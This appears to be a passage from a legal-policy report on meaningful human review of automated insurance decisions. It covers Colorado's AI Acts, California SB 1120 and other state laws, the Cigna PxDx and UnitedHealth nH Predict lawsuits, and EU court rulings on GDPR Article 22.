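Colorado's legislators have also written an appeal to a human reviewer into law, though not for insurance decisions. Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covered systems that were at least a substantial factor in important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, health care and insurance. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the law's duties, which include reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, impact assessments and a risk management programme.

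The law let people appeal adverse decisions, and the appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible. It did not define what the reviewer had to do. It also treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to the 2021 insurance statute and its rules, so it would not have given applicants they refused a right to appeal.

This law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and soon called for changes. In 2025 several competing bills failed before legislators agreed to postpone the start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in court. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* also reports that a federal court issued an injunction and that the US Department of Justice intervened.

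In May 2026 the legislature repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. The new Act focuses on telling people about automated decisions. Companies no longer have to do annual impact assessments or maintain risk management programmes. Consumers keep the rights to correct their data and to obtain human review (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

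Legislators also defined the review this time. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a person can request "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. The company must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who:

- considers relevant, available primary evidence
- has training in how to conduct the review
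- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors

An appeal would fail this definition if the reviewer worked like the refused applicant's underwriter, who has the authority but lacks the primary evidence and does not understand the score. The definition sets no minimum time, but 40 seconds is hardly enough to consider a medical history. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, include a similar test but do not list insurance among the areas they cover. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a reviewer in California must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

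### The dispute over the new Act's details

Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt detailed rules. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision-maker whenever feasible. Upper management could not steer the reviewer's decision, and no automated decision system could assist with it. The company would have to record the time of the review, the evidence available to the reviewer, and the reviewer's training and written reasons. An examiner could use these records to check how long a review took and whether the reviewer had any evidence to examine.

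One of the draft's examples describes a much less demanding review, requested by a customer who was refused a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. A life insurer could decide most appeals in the same way. The example is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence where it is available.

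The Department issued a revised draft in October. Crenshaw (2026) criticised it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft would have regulators presume that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the software's output and the outcome was consistent with that output. Crenshaw argues that a trained reviewer may agree with an accurate tool for good reasons of her own, so the presumption confuses correlation with causation and discourages companies from using reviewers.

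The objection to drawing conclusions from agreement alone is fair, but companies could rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. They can prove this far more easily than a consumer can disprove it. Crenshaw also writes that the Act requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. This omits the duty to consider primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output, the two requirements that a nominal review would fail.

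### Why the new definition does not reach most insurers

None of this would help the refused applicant, because the Act deems insurers that are subject to the 2021 statute to be in compliance "in the practice of insurance". Colorado's most exact definition of human review therefore does not bind the life, car and health insurers that Regulation 10-1-1 covers. Health insurers are generally also exempt as organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. Sparing companies two sets of rules on the same subject makes sense, but the insurance rules contain no equivalent right to a human review. Legislators confirmed that the insurance commissioner may adopt new rules on notices and disclosures to consumers, but they added nothing similar on review.

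The rewrite of Colorado's general AI law could weaken the new health law, House Bill 26-1139. The health law takes its definition of an AI system from a subsection of the general law, but that subsection now defines automated decision-making technology instead. The new definition excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An insurer could therefore argue that a doctor who denies care after reading only a software summary of the patient's record has not used AI.

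It is less clear whether home insurers are exempt from the new Act. The Division has not extended Regulation 10-1-1 to them, but the exemption depends on the 2021 statute, not the regulation. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law gives the example of a home insurer that is subject to the Act and whose contractor uses software to deny a claim without human involvement. The insurer must explain the denial to the customer, but the Department does not explain which insurers would be subject to the Act. The Act specifically requires insurers outside the exemption only to provide notices and disclosures, so it is debatable whether their customers could also demand a human review.

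## US laws that require a clinician to decide health claims

*California SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars software from denying care on medical grounds during utilization review and lists what a clinician must consider before denying it. The law came almost two years before Colorado's new health law and covers the roles of clinicians and AI in more detail.

### Which decisions SB 1120 covers

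The law makes similar changes to two older statutes. One governs health care service plans, such as health maintenance organisations, and the other governs "disability insurers", a legal category in California that includes ordinary health insurers. The law covers decisions made before, during and after treatment, so an insurer has the same duties whether it is refusing to pay for a completed blood test or to authorise a planned surgery.

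SB 1120 requires a clinician to decide a claim only when the decision rests at least partly on medical necessity. Insurers also refuse claims because a policy excludes the treatment or a doctor's office entered the wrong billing code, and the law lets them use any person or software to make those refusals. This gives insurers some incentive to classify a refusal as administrative.

The law mostly doesn't cover approvals either. It forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care and leaves ordinary staff free to approve requests. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which, read literally, includes a finding that care is necessary. But that sentence refers to an older rule about denials and modifications, so automatic approval is probably still lawful.

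The word "delay" extends the older rule, because a tool that sets a request aside for further checks may hold up treatment even if a doctor later approves the request. The law also limits how long the insurer can take, normally to five business days, or to 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. It sets no minimum time for the review itself.

### What the clinician has to consider

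California law already allowed only a licensed physician or other licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to deny or modify a request for medical reasons. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists the existing limits on utilization review and the penalties for breaking them.

California's SB 1120 requires the clinician to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Colorado's health law has no such list. A doctor in California who saw only a score and a one-line reason would not meet this requirement, however long she looked at them. But she must consider the medical history only "as applicable", and an insurer could argue that it never applies to a routine test.

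The software must also use the individual patient's clinical information and may not rely solely on a group dataset. It must not discriminate unlawfully or "supplant" clinicians' decisions, and the insurer must periodically review its results. These clauses fit oddly with the ban on denials, because they regulate how the tool reaches a "determination" that it is not allowed to make. The most workable reading is that software may recommend a denial if a clinician then makes her own decision. The law doesn't require her to form a view before she sees the recommendation, so automation bias could still affect her decision.

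The regulators can inspect the tool during audits and compliance reviews. Insurers must file their written review procedures, including how they use and oversee the software, and give them to anyone who asks, whereas Colorado's reports are confidential. The regulator of health care service plans also checks compliance during its regular on-site surveys and can fine a plan for each failure.

Patients receive the clinical reasons for a denial in writing. The treating doctor also receives the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible, and can call to ask what that clinician read. But the law does not require insurers to record which documents a reviewer opened, how long the review took or how often the reviewer disagreed with the software, and a regulator could not learn these things by inspecting the software alone.

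### Medicare Advantage and the later state laws

SB 1120 has little effect on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare, because federal law displaces most state rules for them. Since 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, has required these plans to decide medical necessity based on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

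In February 2024, CMS issued guidance applying these rules to algorithms. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but it cannot end the care based on that prediction alone. CMS proposed further rules on AI later that year but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas all passed laws in 2025. Their wording differs in ways that matter to a reviewer.

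| Law | Main rule for denials on medical grounds | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a clinician decides from the patient's individual information | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make the adverse decision, wholly or partly | September 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care, or replace the clinician's role | October 2025 |
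| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for the decision | January 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent medical judgment | July 2026 |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | No denial solely on an AI system's output without a professional's review and approval | January 2027 |

Nebraska's clause is the easiest to satisfy. Read on its own, it permits a denial if the insurer can point to any basis besides the AI, and an insurer might argue that a doctor's signature is enough. Texas has the strictest wording on software, but it is unclear what makes a decision "partly" automated. If a doctor's decision to follow a software recommendation counts, Texas has banned recommendations to deny. If it doesn't, the Texas clause may require little more than having a person at the end of the process.

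Arizona's law focuses on the reviewer rather than the software. It bars the medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software, a nurse or a colleague. Signing denials in batches would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Maryland largely follows California but also requires insurers to tell the regulator whether they used AI in their adverse decisions, which helps the regulator decide where to look. None of the six sets a minimum time for review.

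Many American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. None of the state laws covers these plans, because the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, prevents states from applying their insurance laws to them. The same company could therefore handle claims from two patients with the same illness when only one of them has a right under state law to a clinician's decision.

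Florida's legislators have considered extending this requirement beyond health insurance. Bills for the 2025 and 2026 sessions would have required a qualified human professional to make any decision to deny a claim, including claims on home and car insurance. That person would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of any algorithm, and the insurer would have had to record who decided and when. The 2025 bill failed, and it is unclear what became of the 2026 bill. Both bills covered claims but not applications, so they would not have helped someone whose application for life insurance was refused.

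### PxDx and the doctors who signed in batches

The best-known dispute about a clinician's signature began in March 2023 with *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an article by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The article described a system that the health insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments that it accepts for particular illnesses. When a doctor bills for a test that is not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a Cigna medical director to sign.

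Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed these denials in batches without opening a patient's file. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. This would have taken her a working week at the average speed, and about eight months of full-time work at the 40 seconds that the life insurance underwriter spends on a refusal.

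Cigna's system saves money only if each review costs little. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built it, said Cigna used to pay many small claims because examining them cost more than the bill. According to former executives, an ordinary denial goes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, so a $200 review of each one would have cost more than it saved.

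A duty to read the file would catch mistakes and also make many small denials not worth issuing. Muney defended the system by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. If the list is right and the patient's circumstances are irrelevant, having a doctor read every file only adds cost.

Nick van Terheyden's bone pain led his doctor to suspect a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified.

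Cigna disputes much of this account. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company called PxDx a simple process for speeding up payment and said it is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". It also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Neither point would exempt PxDx from SB 1120, which applies to any "software tool" and to reviews after treatment. The first point could matter in states whose laws cover only AI.

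Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a patients' lawsuit in California, but did not offer another figure. It wrote that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That description omits the patient's medical history, which a clinician in California must now consider where applicable. Cigna's process could therefore fall short of current law even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong.

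### What the Cigna court has decided

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, before SB 1120 existed. They relied on ERISA, on their plans' promise that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and on California's older rule about clinicians. Cigna answered that its medical directors did decide, because they used the system.

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that Cigna's reading of the plan conflicts with its plain language because it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the California rule, he wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". Under this ruling, a qualified person's signature is not enough if software made the decision.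 The ruling is more useful on human review than anything in the NAIC bulletin, although it comes from one trial judge interpreting one plan and one statute.

He did not find that the doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or left the files unopened. At that stage of a lawsuit the court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a breach. Cigna also won several points:

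- The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.
- Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and those three had none.
- The court dismissed another plaintiff's claim under California law, though he could continue under ERISA.

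The judge also held that ERISA does not override the California rule, because the rule regulates insurance. He reasoned that Californians can no longer accept decisions by software in exchange for a lower premium, and that requiring clinicians will probably lead insurers to pay more claims. His reasoning fits Muney's account of the costs. It also helps states with similar laws, at least for policies that an insurer underwrites itself.

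The case has since narrowed. The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, and one of the remaining three left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). That leaves Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch with the ERISA claim, and apparently only Dababneh with the claim under California law. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) recorded that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class of patients, with the last brief on that request due in March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar pending case against Cigna in Connecticut shares witnesses and documents with this one, so evidence about how the doctors worked could emerge in either.

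### nH Predict and the cost of disagreeing

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth raises a different problem, because a reviewer who has read the file may still not feel free to act on it. The case began in Minnesota in November 2023 and concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, but he separates what the complaint alleges from what reporters found.

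The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm to override the judgment of patients' doctors.

In 2023, the health news site STAT reported, based on internal documents, that naviHealth aimed to keep rehabilitation stays that year within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline.

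Suppose an employee follows ten patients, and the tool predicts 20 days for each. If the target applies to her average, she has two days to spare across all ten. One patient with an infection who needs six more days would put her over the target, unless others left early. If the target applies to each patient separately, she has less than five hours to spare for each. She would be allowed to disagree with every prediction, but she would have good reason not to. An examiner who found that stays closely matched the predictions could not tell whether the tool was accurate or the staff were afraid of missing the target.

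SB 1120's rules for health care service plans cover the reviewer's licence, competence and information, but not how her employer judges her work. Federal rules for most employer and individual health cover forbid insurers from basing pay or promotion on how likely someone is to support denials. Those rules do not govern Medicare Advantage, and a company could argue that it rewards staff for matching a forecast, not for denying claims. To protect reviewers' independence, a state would also have to ban targets for agreeing with the software.

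UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said it is a guide for telling families and caregivers what help a patient may need, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker’s, a health industry publication. If that is right, nH Predict would count as support in the NAIC's terms. But if UnitedHealth enforced the target that staff match the prediction within 1%, and those staff had a part in coverage decisions, the tool influenced the outcome. In a *Joint Status Report* (2025), the company also reserved the arguments that federal Medicare law overrides all the claims, that the patients skipped mandatory appeals and that they sued the wrong party.

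### How few patients appeal

The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients who were denied coverage appealed, and that about 90% of those who appealed won. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would look again at the other 99,800. Patients who appeal are not a random sample, so the 90% figure can't be the algorithm's error rate, though news reports often describe it that way.

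Potter also reports that Medicare Advantage plans as a whole denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. The 12% covers all kinds of care, while the 0.2% covers only the denials in the lawsuit, so one can't be used to check the other. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal PxDx denials. At any of these rates, most patients who are denied never get a second review, so a law that relied on appeals to supply human judgment would miss them.

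### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

No court has decided whether UnitedHealth required its staff to follow the predictions or used them to end care. According to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the patients continue with claims that the company broke the terms of its own coverage documents. As in the Cigna case, the plaintiffs depend heavily on what the insurer promised. An insurer that promised less about who reviews claims would be harder to sue on this ground, although it would still have to follow the CMS rules.

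In September 2025 a judge refused to let UnitedHealth limit the first stage of document disclosure. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker's, reports that in March 2026 the court granted the patients' requests for documents fully or partly in six of seven categories. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* lists staff training, analyses of nH Predict, projected savings and government investigations among the subjects, with some documents dating back to 2017. The training material could show what the company told staff to do when they disagreed with a prediction.

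A decision is still a long way off. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have slipped. In its September *Scheduling Order*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to mid-October and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule. At the same hearing, the judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint.

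The plaintiffs had opposed that amendment because it added a new defence only weeks before their expert reports were due. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that their premiums paid for a claims review as well as cover, and that they would not have paid as much had they known nH Predict would replace that review. If a court accepts this argument, an insurer could owe customers money for a review that never took place, even if the denial was correct.

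## Court rulings on Article 22 of the GDPR

The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rely heavily on their insurers' promises about who would review claims. People in the EU do not need such a promise because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions. European courts have had to decide how much human involvement keeps a decision from counting as solely automated. The leading rulings concern credit scores and taxi apps, so they apply to insurers mostly by analogy.

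### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people a right to avoid any solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke, even though the wording suggests that a person has to claim it. The CJEU's interpretation binds national courts. An insurer that lets software alone refuse applicants without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no applicant complains. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

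The GDPR does not define a "decision". A refusal letter clearly contains one, but until 2023 it was uncertain whether an earlier step, such as a vendor's score, could also count.

The word "solely" has caused more trouble. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes it as a long-standing concern. European guidelines from 2018 treat a token gesture by a person as no involvement, whereas a literal reading of "solely" would let an insurer avoid Article 22 with a single click by an underwriter. The GDPR itself has no test for how much the person must do.

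Whether the effect is serious enough depends on the kind of insurance decision.

| Decision | Is the effect serious enough? | Exceptions the insurer could try |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an application | Probably, because the applicant goes without cover | Necessity for a contract, or explicit consent |
| Raising a price | Probably not for a 2% surcharge, but probably for a price that puts cover out of reach | Necessity for a contract, or explicit consent |
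| Denying a claim | Yes, because the decision settles what the insurer will pay under the contract | Necessity for a contract, explicit consent or national law |

### The exceptions and the safeguards

An insurer may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person concerned. A company that sells travel insurance online within seconds can fairly argue that it needs software to decide. A life insurer that already employs underwriters will find it harder to explain why a person could not have decided.

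Explicit consent is another exception, but the person has to give it freely. An applicant who must accept an automated decision or go without a quote has little choice, so an insurer that relies on consent would be safer if it also offered the option of a decision by an underwriter. The remaining exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided the law protects the person's interests.

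Life and health insurers also may not base a solely automated decision on health data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. An insurer whose software uses an applicant's medical history therefore cannot rely on the contract exception alone. The same restriction could apply to external consumer data, because pharmacy purchases can reveal an illness.

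An insurer that uses the contract or consent exception must give the person at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance to state their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. The refused applicant could write that the court record in his file belongs to another man, and someone at the insurer would have to reconsider the refusal. Article 22 does not specify this reviewer's qualifications, the information she must consider or the record she must keep. If she saw only the same score and one-line reason as the first underwriter, she could not tell whether the underwriter was right.

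Offering human intervention is a condition for making some solely automated decisions lawfully, and does not turn them into decisions by a person.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other companies. A lender refused credit to a consumer, known in the case as OQ, based on a SCHUFA score. According to lawyer Thomas Helbing's case summary, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

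In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

An analysis on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) separates two arguments in the judgment. The first is based on the Wiesbaden court's report that too low a score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so in practice the score determined the outcome. The second concerns a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation. The bank would have owed one but could not have given it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

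The judgment does not ban scoring, since an agency can still use one of the exceptions. It gives no percentage for "almost all" and no method for measuring how strongly a company draws on a score. The CJEU took the Wiesbaden court's description of the banks' practice as given, and national courts will have to establish the facts in other cases.

### SCHUFA applied to a vendor's insurance score

The refused applicant's case has the same structure. A vendor calculates a score, the insurer makes the formal decision, and the underwriter confirms 99 of every 100 recommendations to refuse. If the applicant lived in the EU, he could argue that the vendor's score is the decision because a low score almost always leads to a refusal. The CJEU's wording refers to a person's ability to meet payment commitments, while an insurance score may predict claims or early death. A court would probably still extend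 the ruling to insurance, because neither of the CJEU's two arguments depends on what the score predicts.

The insurer could argue that an underwriter can agree with a score without relying on it. Suppose a second insurer's underwriters order medical records, telephone applicants and still agree with the score 99 times in 100 because it is accurate. They may draw mainly on the records. The refused applicant's underwriter has only the score and one line of explanation, so she has little else to draw on. Both companies have the same override rate, and a court could distinguish them only by examining what the underwriters read and did.

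If a third insurer's underwriters agree with the score less often, overruling 15 of every 100 recommendations, the score no longer decides almost all cases. But some of the other 85 applicants may have received a refusal that nobody examined. It is unclear whether a court should consider how strongly the insurer draws on the score in general or how strongly it drew on the score for the applicant who sued.

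Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that SCHUFA also places the duty to comply with Article 22 on the credit agency, not just on the lender. A vendor that sells the same score to two insurers could therefore be making automated decisions for only one of them, because that insurer's underwriters follow the score and the other's do not. This gives the vendor a reason to find out how its customers review refusals, and perhaps to set conditions in its contracts.

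This may help the applicant less than it appears to. The vendor could remove the other man's court record and recalculate the score, but only the insurer could reopen the application and issue a life insurance policy. Whether the applicant can demand that under Article 22 depends on whether the insurer's own refusal was solely automated, and therefore on whether the underwriter's 40-second review counts as meaningful human involvement.

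The gap that worried the CJEU in SCHUFA arose because one company knew how the score worked and another made the decision. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling within a single organisation. The case concerned software that estimated jobseekers' prospects for the public employment service's own advisers. The court held that the estimate could be an automated decision if it largely determined how the advisers treated the person. On that reasoning, an insurer could not avoid SCHUFA by arguing that it builds its own score and can explain everything itself.

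### The explanation owed after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An applicant cannot contest a score effectively without knowing what lowered it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered how much a company has to tell the applicant. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute over the explanation she was owed eventually reached the CJEU.

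In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the CJEU held that a woman whose credit was assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. It does not have to disclose the algorithm, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes, and a complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not use it. The judges suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

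Such an explanation could be short for the refused applicant. Suppose the insurer's threshold is 600 and he scored 560. The vendor could tell him that the court record lowered his score by 80 points, so he would have scored 640 without it. He would then know that the record mattered and that correcting it should change the recommendation. He could not learn either fact from a letter that mentioned only "external data indicators".

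Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secret protection. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a protected secret must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which decides what the person may see, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. An insurer therefore could not refuse an explanation just because its vendor's method is confidential. It would need a contract that lets it get the information from the vendor.

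An applicant could therefore learn more about the score than the underwriter who confirmed it. The ruling does not require the insurer to show the underwriter the same explanation, but once the explanation exists, the insurer would have little excuse for showing her only one line.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If the underwriter played a real part in the refusal, the applicant may lose his right to it, although the AI Act has a separate right to an explanation that does not require a solely automated decision. He would keep his general rights to see his personal data and have mistakes corrected. Those rights could be enough if he recognises that the court record is not his, but they would not tell him how much the record had affected the score.

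### Uber, Ola and the symbolic review

In SCHUFA, the CJEU could treat the score as the decision without examining what the bank's staff did, but the Amsterdam courts had to examine what the human reviewers did. Drivers for the taxi apps Uber and Ola had asked how the companies used their data. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, which was the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). Drivers whom Uber had barred from its app for alleged fraud were less successful. The court accepted Uber's claim that its employees had reviewed their cases.

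The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, rejecting Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" and finding that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, records that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers about the deactivations, which cost them much of their income. The court was also not satisfied that the reviewers were sufficiently qualified and knowledgeable. In the view of the law firm BDK Advokati, the case shows that the person who intervenes must be authorised and competent to change the decision.

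The main change on appeal was how much proof the court required. Only Uber knew who had reviewed the cases, what they had read and whether they ever disagreed with the software. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a general description of Uber's process was not enough. One of the four drivers still lost because he had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to reject his request for information, so people who went through the same system can get different outcomes.

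The refused applicant's insurer would have a weak defence in such a case. It could prove that its underwriter had the authority to overrule the score, but not that she considered doing so for this applicant. If the system recorded when she opened his file, the insurer's own evidence would show that she spent 40 seconds on it. To convince a court, an insurer needs records of the documents its underwriter read and the reasons for her decision.

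The court decided two other cases on the same day. According to WageIndicator, one concerned Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers, setting fares in advance and calculating ratings, and the other concerned Ola's allocation of rides, its profile of each driver's earnings and its "fraud probability score". The judges were more willing than the District Court to find that such systems significantly affect drivers. Insurers also set individual prices and use software to detect fraud, but this similarity does not show that every insurance price has a significant effect. Although a single ride matters less than a year's insurance, drivers depend on a long series of rides for their income.

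*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information in the three cases and refused to let the companies withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets. Enforcement was slower, and Eurofound reports a further ruling against Uber in October 2023, six months after the appeal.

These judgments are limited as precedents because they come from one Dutch court and the drivers were asking for information rather than a new decision. A driver who won could find out why Uber had barred him, but the company did not have to let him back. An insurance applicant who won a similar case would get an explanation of the refusal and perhaps grounds for a second case.

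### Germany's exception for insurance claims

Article 22 lets countries authorise some automated decisions by law, and Germany has done so for insurers. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act permits solely automated decisions about benefits under an insurance contract in two situations.

The first case in which section 37 allows a fully automated decision is when the insurer grants the person's request. The exception is needed even though few people would object to being paid, because a payment also has legal effects. It is most useful where the insurer has no contract with the person it pays. If a driver damages someone else's car, for example, the owner claims from the driver's insurer without being its customer. The insurer could not easily rely on the contract exception, but section 37 allows it to use software to approve the claim in full.

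The other situation concerns medical bills. German doctors and dentists charge private patients under binding fee schedules, and private health insurers check the bills against them. An insurer may let software apply those schedules even if the insurer then pays less than the patient claimed. It must offer her human intervention, a chance to state her view and a way to contest the result, and it must tell her about these rights no later than when it informs her of the reduced payment.

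Suppose a patient submits a dentist's bill for €600, and the software finds that the fee schedule allows only €520. The insurer can pay €520 without anyone reviewing the claim, as long as its letter tells her she can ask for a person to do so. That person could check whether the dentist recorded an unusually difficult procedure that justifies the higher fee.

The section 37 exception does not cover a judgment that treatment was unnecessary. Cigna's PxDx system compares procedures with diagnoses, not with a fee schedule, so section 37 probably would not permit an insurer to automate such denials. The exception also does not cover applications for insurance, because a refused applicant never had a contract. The insurer would need the applicant's explicit consent or an argument that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a contract.

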